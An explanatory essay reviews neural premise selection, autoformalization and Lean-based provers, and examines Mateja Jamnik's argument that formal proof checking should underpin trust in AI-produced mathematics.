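On PISA, Magnushammer proved 59.5% of the theorems and Sledgehammer 38.3%. The choice of facts clearly mattered to this lead, though trying so many proof methods could also have contributed. A standard text-search formula with the same methods and time proved only 30.6%. Re-ranking contributed little. In a test with a smaller network, leaving it out lowered the score from 56.3% to 54.2%.

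The *Thor* paper had reported a 25.7% success rate for Sledgehammer on PISA. Mikuła and colleagues don't explain why their figure is higher, but it is probably because they ran Sledgehammer with several groups of settings and counted a theorem as proved if any run succeeded. This method also makes the comparison fairer to Sledgehammer.

Replacing Sledgehammer with Magnushammer in Thor raised Thor's score from 57.0% to 71.0%, with about a quarter of the parameters. Magnushammer alone scored 59.5%, which was better than the original Thor, even though it had to finish each theorem in a single step. Many PISA theorems evidently have very short proofs once a program finds the right facts.

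Lean had no general-purpose hammer until Jiang and four colleagues built LeanHammer in 2025, described in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*. Like Magnushammer, it selected facts by comparing vectors and included randomly chosen unhelpful facts in training. Without the unhelpful facts, the share of needed facts among the top 32 fell from 71.9% to 59.5%, though the proof rate hardly changed. LeanHammer dropped re-ranking, which had not helped in early tests, probably because a hammer can tolerate irrelevant facts much better than missing ones. It also brought back an outside prover.

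With its largest network, LeanHammer proved 30.1% of a set of held-out theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and 33.3% when it could try four variants of its procedure. Given exactly the facts the human proofs used, it reached 43.0%, so better premise selection alone could add about ten points at most.

### Turning formal libraries into prose

Jiang, Li and Jamnik built MMA, a dataset of the paired formal and English statements that Wu and colleagues had lacked. They had GPT-4 translate 244,000 Isabelle statements and 88,000 Lean statements into English, at a cost of about $3,500. They then trained other models to translate the English back into the formal originals. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, in *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization*.

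Translating formal statements into English is easier than the reverse because a formal statement contains everything that its English version needs. English statements often leave details out. For example, "Two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 sum to 3" leaves the reader to assume that the roots are different, which a formal version has to state. Errors also do less harm in this direction because, even if the English is slightly wrong, the model still learns to produce formal statements that people wrote and a proof assistant accepted.

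Jiang and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4's translations and judged 74% to be completely correct. The most common error was misinterpreting a concept. For example, GPT-4 treated the type `eint` as the integers with both positive and negative infinity, when it includes only positive infinity.

They trained LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on Isabelle alone, on Lean alone and on both. Each model translated 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. Two experts rated how much work each translation would take to correct, without knowing which model had produced it. The table gives the share that needed at most trivial corrections.

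| Model and target language | Trained on the target language only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Isabelle | 6% | 18% |
| LLaMA, Lean | 10% | 16% |
| Mistral, Isabelle | 20% | 29% |
| Mistral, Lean | 26% | 31% |

Training on both languages helped in every case, although for Lean the difference in average correction effort was within the margin of error. It is less clear that using two languages was the reason, since some of the benefit may have come from training on more distinct examples. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the Lean-only model went through its 88,000 pairs about 13 times, while the model trained on both languages went through 332,000 pairs about three times.

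In *Lean-ing on Quality*, Chan, Souliman and colleagues (2025) argue that high-quality data works better than diverse data. They produced 348 pairs from Lean's library by giving GPT-4 six worked examples in its prompt, whereas MMA's prompt had none. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, did better on ProofNet after training on these pairs than after training on MMA, which has about 150 times as much text.

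| | MMA study | *Lean-ing on Quality* |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | LLaMA 33B, Mistral 7B | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) |
| What varied | one formal language or two | prompt, amount of data and number of languages, all at once |
| Measure | experts' ratings of translations | loss, which measures how well the model predicts the reference text |
| Result | lower correction effort with two languages | loss of 3.12, against 3.88 with MMA |

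The 2025 result is much weaker evidence. Chan and colleagues, whose paper began as a Stanford course project, did not check whether any translation was correct. Jiang and colleagues had already found loss and similar measures unreliable. Isabelle accepted statements from their Isabelle-only models more often than statements from their models trained on both languages, but the experts rated the Isabelle-only models' statements worse. The six-example prompt also followed ProofNet's own method, so the English it produced may simply have resembled the English in the test.

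Chan and colleagues didn't test whether a second language helps when data quality stays the same, so their result doesn't contradict the MMA study. They may still be right that better prompts would have made MMA more useful per dollar.

### Successors and the move to Lean

Some of the strongest open provers still use informal outlines. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 both do so, often by including the outlines as comments within the formal code. Other successors address two limits of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. It needed a formal statement to start from, and its formal proof could depart from the draft.

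*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) translates a theorem and its proof together. It finds similar Lean proofs by comparing vectors, much as Magnushammer finds facts, and shows them to a language model, which writes a translation and repairs it using Lean's error messages. A translation counts as correct only if a program can prove its theorem equivalent to a reference version. With 32 attempts per problem, the system beat the model it was built on by 31.14 points on this measure but by only 1.64 points on whether Lean accepted the proof, so most of the improvement was in proving the right theorem.

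ProofFlow is designed to preserve the structure of the original argument. It first maps which steps of the informal proof depend on which others, then turns each step into a separate lemma that may use only the earlier ones it depends on. Without this restriction, a prover can take shortcuts. In one case, it proved the third step directly from the first, leaving the second unused. When a step fails, the system tries to prove its negation, which can reveal a mistake in the original text.

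Cabral and colleagues score each step on whether it keeps its meaning, passes Lean's check and depends on the right earlier steps. ProofFlow averaged 0.545 out of 1 on 184 undergraduate problems, compared with 0.123 for translating whole proofs at once. The gap somewhat overstates ProofFlow's advantage, because it gets full marks for dependencies by design.

All these successors use Lean. In 2022 Isabelle was the natural choice because it had one of the largest libraries, a proof style suited to sketches, and Sledgehammer. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* adds that the software for connecting neural models to Isabelle, which Jiang had helped write, was relatively mature. These advantages probably matter less now that language models can write whole Lean proofs and Lean has its own hammer. Jiang and Li have also moved to Lean, Jiang with LeanHammer and Li as a co-author of Pythagoras-Prover,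 a 2026 family of Lean provers.

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Pythagoras-Prover* that their larger model solves 93.0% of the miniF2F test problems. That is about 227 of the 244, compared with 96 for *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* with human drafts, though in a different proof assistant. It is the best score among open-source provers, a ranking that excludes systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and may do better. On PutnamBench, which uses harder university competition problems, the same Pythagoras-Prover model solves only 93 of 672.

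Leang and colleagues also tested provers on altered versions of the miniF2F problems, and every model did worse. This is what we would expect from Rute's objection if the models had partly learned the original problems. But some alterations make a statement more general, which may make it harder to prove.

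## Jamnik's case for formal proof as a basis for trust

Jamnik was trying to combine human intuition with formal checking long before language models could write proofs. For her doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1990s, she studied proofs by diagram, which logicians generally considered too loose to count as formal. In a 1995 lecture in Edinburgh, the mathematician Roger Penrose claimed that computers could not automate them. Jamnik, Bundy and Green took this as a challenge and built a system called DIAMOND, which they present in *On Automating Diagrammatic Proofs of Arithmetic Arguments* (1999).

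### From dot diagrams to a general proof

Their main example is that the first n odd numbers add up to n²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

In a square of n² dots, two adjacent sides form an L-shape of 2n − 1 dots, because each side has n dots and they share a corner. Removing the L-shape leaves a square of side n − 1, and repeating this splits the whole square into L-shapes of 2n − 1, …, 5, 3 and 1 dots.

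Most people can see from one picture that this works for every n, but any particular picture has only one size. DIAMOND gets from particular pictures to a general proof in three steps:

1. **Examples.** The user proves the theorem for two numbers, such as 3 and 4, by choosing operations on squares of dots. For n = 4, the user cuts off an L-shape and then removes pairs of dots from its ends 3 times, until a single dot remains. For n = 3, it takes 2 times.
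2. **Generalization.** DIAMOND looks for a recipe that fits both examples. It assumes that the number of repetitions has the form an + b, solves 4a + b = 3 and 3a + b = 2, and gets n − 1.
3. **Verification.** DIAMOND proves by induction that the recipe always works. Cutting an L-shape from a square of side n + 1 leaves a square of side n, which the recipe already handles.

This rests on the constructive ω-rule, which lets us conclude that a statement holds for every n if a single program can produce a proof for each n.

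Jamnik and colleagues developed DIAMOND on three theorems and then used it to prove 26 others. In her interview with Starreveld, Jamnik says that this "dispelled the long-held assumption that diagrams cannot be formal". That seems fair for the theorems about whole numbers that DIAMOND could handle, although the verification step works on symbolic descriptions such as "square of side n", because nobody can draw a square of unspecified size. The user also had to supply the idea of each proof. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* later divided the work in a similar way.

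### Why errors survive in informal proofs

In *What is a proof?* (2005), Bundy, Jamnik and Fugard use the same three steps to explain how a faulty proof can convince mathematicians for years. Their example is Euler's theorem that V − E + F = 2 for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, so a cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

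The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy argued for the theorem by removing one face, which lowers V − E + F by 1, and flattening the rest. He then drew diagonals until only triangles remained and took the triangles away one at a time. Neither of these steps changes the total, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original total was 2.

But a cube with a cubical hole inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Bundy, Jamnik and Fugard argue that Cauchy had a recipe that worked on familiar examples but never verified that it worked on every polyhedron. Such verification is the third step in DIAMOND. When there are infinitely many possible examples, a counterexample may take a long time to find. They suggest that many human proofs work like this, though in 2005 they had not yet run the psychological experiments that could test the idea.

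They also give two cases in which Isabelle exposed errors by famous mathematicians. Jacques Fleuriot found a mistake in how Newton handled infinitely small quantities, and Laura Meikle found that Hilbert's work on geometry relied on what the terms meant, when it should have used only the axioms.

However, a proof assistant would not have settled every question about Euler's theorem. Mathematicians argued over whether the hollow cube was a polyhedron, and under one of the proposed definitions it isn't. To write his proof in Isabelle, Cauchy would have had to choose a definition first, and Isabelle could not have made that choice for him.

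### The argument in 2025

By the time of the interview, in December 2025, Jamnik was applying the same concern to language models. Her argument has four premises:

1. Language models can do a lot of informal mathematics, including finding solutions.
2. They "can't provide correctness guarantees".
3. People therefore can't simply deploy them where safety is critical, especially for decisions about people, as in medicine.
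4. Rule-based systems can provide guarantees, while statistical systems can learn.

Jamnik concludes that researchers should combine learned neural models with rule-based symbolic reasoning in neurosymbolic systems such as Thor.

Computer scientists had made a similar case for software twenty years earlier. *The Nature of Mathematical Proof* (Bundy, Atiyah and colleagues, 2005) describes their argument that proofs of a program's correctness are so long, and people make so many mistakes, that only a fully computer-checked proof should be trusted in a safety-critical application.

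The second premise is hard to dispute, but it's also true of people, as Cauchy's proof shows. How much it matters depends on whether readers can spot the mistakes. Jamnik was a senior author of a relevant study, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The team built a platform called CheckMate, where participants ranging from undergraduates to professors worked on undergraduate-level proofs with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without knowing which model they were using. They rated each response from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The dataset covers 261 interactions.

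The ratings of correctness and helpfulness were closely related, with a correlation of 0.83. They sometimes differed, as when a response with several critical errors still contained the outline of a correct proof. More worryingly, some people who had said beforehand that they weren't confident of solving a problem themselves rated wrong answers as completely correct. The study was too small to establish how common this is. These mistakes also make the correlation harder to interpret, because someone who mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will probably find it helpful too.

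Three of the co-authors also tested GPT-4 in more depth:

- William Hart asked it to show that 3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))). It treated the expression under every square root as the same, and kept making school-level algebra mistakes even when Hart led it towards a solution.
- Timothy Gowers found that when he asked for an example with certain properties, it often gave a wrong one and then invented a justification.
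- Wenda Li was more positive. GPT-4 coped well with variations on standard problems and recognised when a changed assumption broke a proof.

The weaknesses in algebra are now mostly gone. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) writes that since the summer of 2026, some difficult research problems can be solved with a single prompt. But better models make verification harder in one respect, because fewer people can check the answers and more of us are in the position of the participants with low confidence. In a sample prompt, Goldberg asks the model to "Build a Lean certificate" along with the paper, which is essentially the combination that Jamnik recommends.

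### What a Lean check leaves open

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. It later withdrew three over a sign error, and none of the three had any Lean code. These numbers are only weak evidence for Jamnik's view. There was one known error among the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, so we would expect about one among the other 325 even if the code made no difference. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel catches mistakes like a sign error in a proof.

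But the theorem in the Lean code may not be the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the main theorem had been checked, though a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume so.

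Even a statement that looks right can be wrong. The post's two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

There are several ways to catch such mistakes.

A Lean expert would notice the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem at once, but some statements are harder to review because they depend on a huge number of definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. According to the Xena post, its writer had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the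 sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

Review is easier when the reviewer already knows what the theorem should state. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how mathematicians can now verify their own papers in Lean with a subscription to a leading AI model.

**Review by another program.** *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the formalization of a research paper among several AI agents. One agent can't edit anything and only compares each Lean statement with the version human researchers supplied. The others start proving only after it approves the statements. The system formalized all seven target theorems from two papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. This kind of review costs much less than a human expert's, but a language model may misread a definition in the same way as the model that formalized it.

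Trying to prove a statement is one way to test whether it is right, since a faulty one may be unprovable, as the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is. According to the Xena post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the classification false. But this test misses statements that are true but too weak. *Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of solving x² − 4x = 0, where a system could prove that 0 is a solution and stop there, although 4 is a solution too. Whether the kernel catches this depends on how the statement is worded, since the answer {0} fails if the theorem has to give the set of all solutions.

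Sivakumar and colleagues also translate Lean statements back into English, a step called informalization, as part of their evaluation. This makes the statements readable to people who don't know Lean, but it can also hide an error. For example, a reader who takes the natural numbers to start at 1 could accept "for all natural numbers a, b and c" without realizing that Lean includes 0.

Compiling the code can be an obstacle too. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. It compiled only on a machine that Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Anyone can check a Lean proof in principle, but checking the largest ones currently requires a machine like that.

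This matters more as AI-written definitions accumulate in libraries that later proofs will use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible and think a poor job would probably cause lasting damage.

### Software and medicine

Jamnik's third premise is about safety-critical uses, and formal proof is already practical for some of them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain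 test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The theorem states this size limit and doesn't cover longer inputs.

Medicine is a much harder case. A proof assistant could check that a program calculates a dose correctly from a given formula, but not that the formula is right for the patient. That depends on clinical evidence, uncertain measurements and what the patient wants, and there is no agreed way to write "this is the best treatment" as a theorem.

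Jamnik's own medical research relies on explanation rather than formal proof. Her research page describes work on decision support in personalised cancer medicine and emphasises explainable predictions for applications "where it is important to understand the machine's output". An explanation helps a doctor to judge a recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Medicine therefore shows why people shouldn't rely on unchecked models, but it isn't a good example of how formal proof can help. Jamnik doesn't claim in the interview that a proof could certify a medical decision.

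### Would informal proofs and good graders be enough?

Some evidence suggests that mathematical AI doesn't need formal proof. As Sivakumar and colleagues note, systems from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language, while ByteDance's Seed-Prover also solved five using formal proofs. More than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code, and so far only three have had to be withdrawn. If a model is nearly always right and a second model can grade its work, formalization may seem like a lot of effort for a small gain in reliability.

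*Epistemic Value of Proof* adds a philosophical objection, arguing that whether someone could formalize an informal proof is irrelevant to its value as a source of knowledge. Jamnik might partly agree. Her work on diagrams started from the observation that diagrams often convey insight better than algebra does, and *What is a proof?* argues that the standard logical account fails to describe how many important proofs work. But her 2025 argument is about correctness, and a proof that gives valuable understanding can still be wrong.

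The case for graders is stronger in practice, but they make mistakes, as GPT-5.2 did when it judged translations in *Beyond Compilation*. Human graders are slow and also make mistakes. Informal grading is probably good enough for deciding which papers to read and for results that little depends on.

The main advantage of formal proof is that it leaves people much less to judge. Someone still has to check that the statement and its definitions are right, but doesn't have to check the proof. In the classification of finite simple groups, the statement and definitions make up about 2% of the code. Someone grading an informal proof has to judge everything correctly, including the steps that look routine, where a sign error is likely.

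### A conjecturer that sets the problems

Jamnik's plans go beyond checking. In the interview she describes a neurosymbolic solver made up of a prover, a proof checker and a conjecturer, which is a program that invents new statements to prove. The goal is to prove a chosen set of target theorems that are still too hard:

1. The conjecturer proposes simple statements.
2. The prover trains on these statements and their proofs.
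3. The system identifies the conjectures that most improved the prover's performance on the targets.
4. The conjecturer produces similar but slightly harder statements, and the cycle repeats.

A conjecturer would help with the shortage of formal data by continually supplying new problems. Expert iteration, which Wu and colleagues used in 2022, can learn only from the problems it has. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *AI for Math*, Jamnik also says that a scarcity of high-quality conjectures limits what AI can learn. As a later step, she wants mathematicians to judge which conjectures are interesting, so that they can use the system to explore.

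Neither the interview nor the abstract gives results, but other groups have built similar systems. The best known is STP, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma released in early 2025. Its conjecturer learns to produce statements that the current prover can only just prove. Jamnik's criterion, improvement on the targets, should keep the training more relevant, but measuring it takes more computation. It may also fail at the start if the targets are so hard that no conjecture makes a measurable difference, because the system then has no basis for selecting conjectures.

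*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) offers some support for the general idea. It models theorems as points in a network and the conjecturer as a process that moves from one theorem to a nearby one. Under a certain assumption, the prover's knowledge grows exponentially with each round. When the assumption fails, the paper proposes choosing conjectures that make the training set more diverse. The result doesn't directly cover Jamnik's design because the model's conjecturer doesn't adapt to what the prover can do at each stage, and that adaptation is central to her proposal.

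Inventing interesting statements has been harder than inventing provable ones. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop of conjecturing and proving that rediscovered a research-level theorem, but acknowledges that the statements it highlights were fairly natural to conjecture and leaves deeper ones to future work. *MECA* (2026) describes an agent meant to automate part of the judgement that Jamnik would leave to mathematicians. The agent starts from a broad research direction and develops each conjecture together with reasons for and against believing it.

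### Universities and companies

Jamnik also says in the interview that academics developed neurosymbolic solvers and companies then scaled them up. She is clearly right about the companies. AxiomProver, Gauss and Aristotle, the formalization systems that *LeanMarathon* describes as able to handle whole papers, are all closed company products, and Google DeepMind built AlphaProof.

The first half is too simple. Universities produced Isabelle, Sledgehammer and the early neural translators, but GPT-f came from OpenAI, and the Cambridge group's main papers had co-authors in industry. More accurately, academics built most of the symbolic part, and academia and industry worked together to combine it with neural methods.

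Jamnik thinks that universities should rely on creativity rather than try to compete with companies on computing power or data. *LeanMarathon*, written mostly by university researchers, is a good example of how that can work. Its main contribution is a way of dividing up the work so that one agent's mistake doesn't ruin the other agents' work. *LeanMarathon* reports that a commercial system, Aristotle, failed on both test papers after tens of hours.
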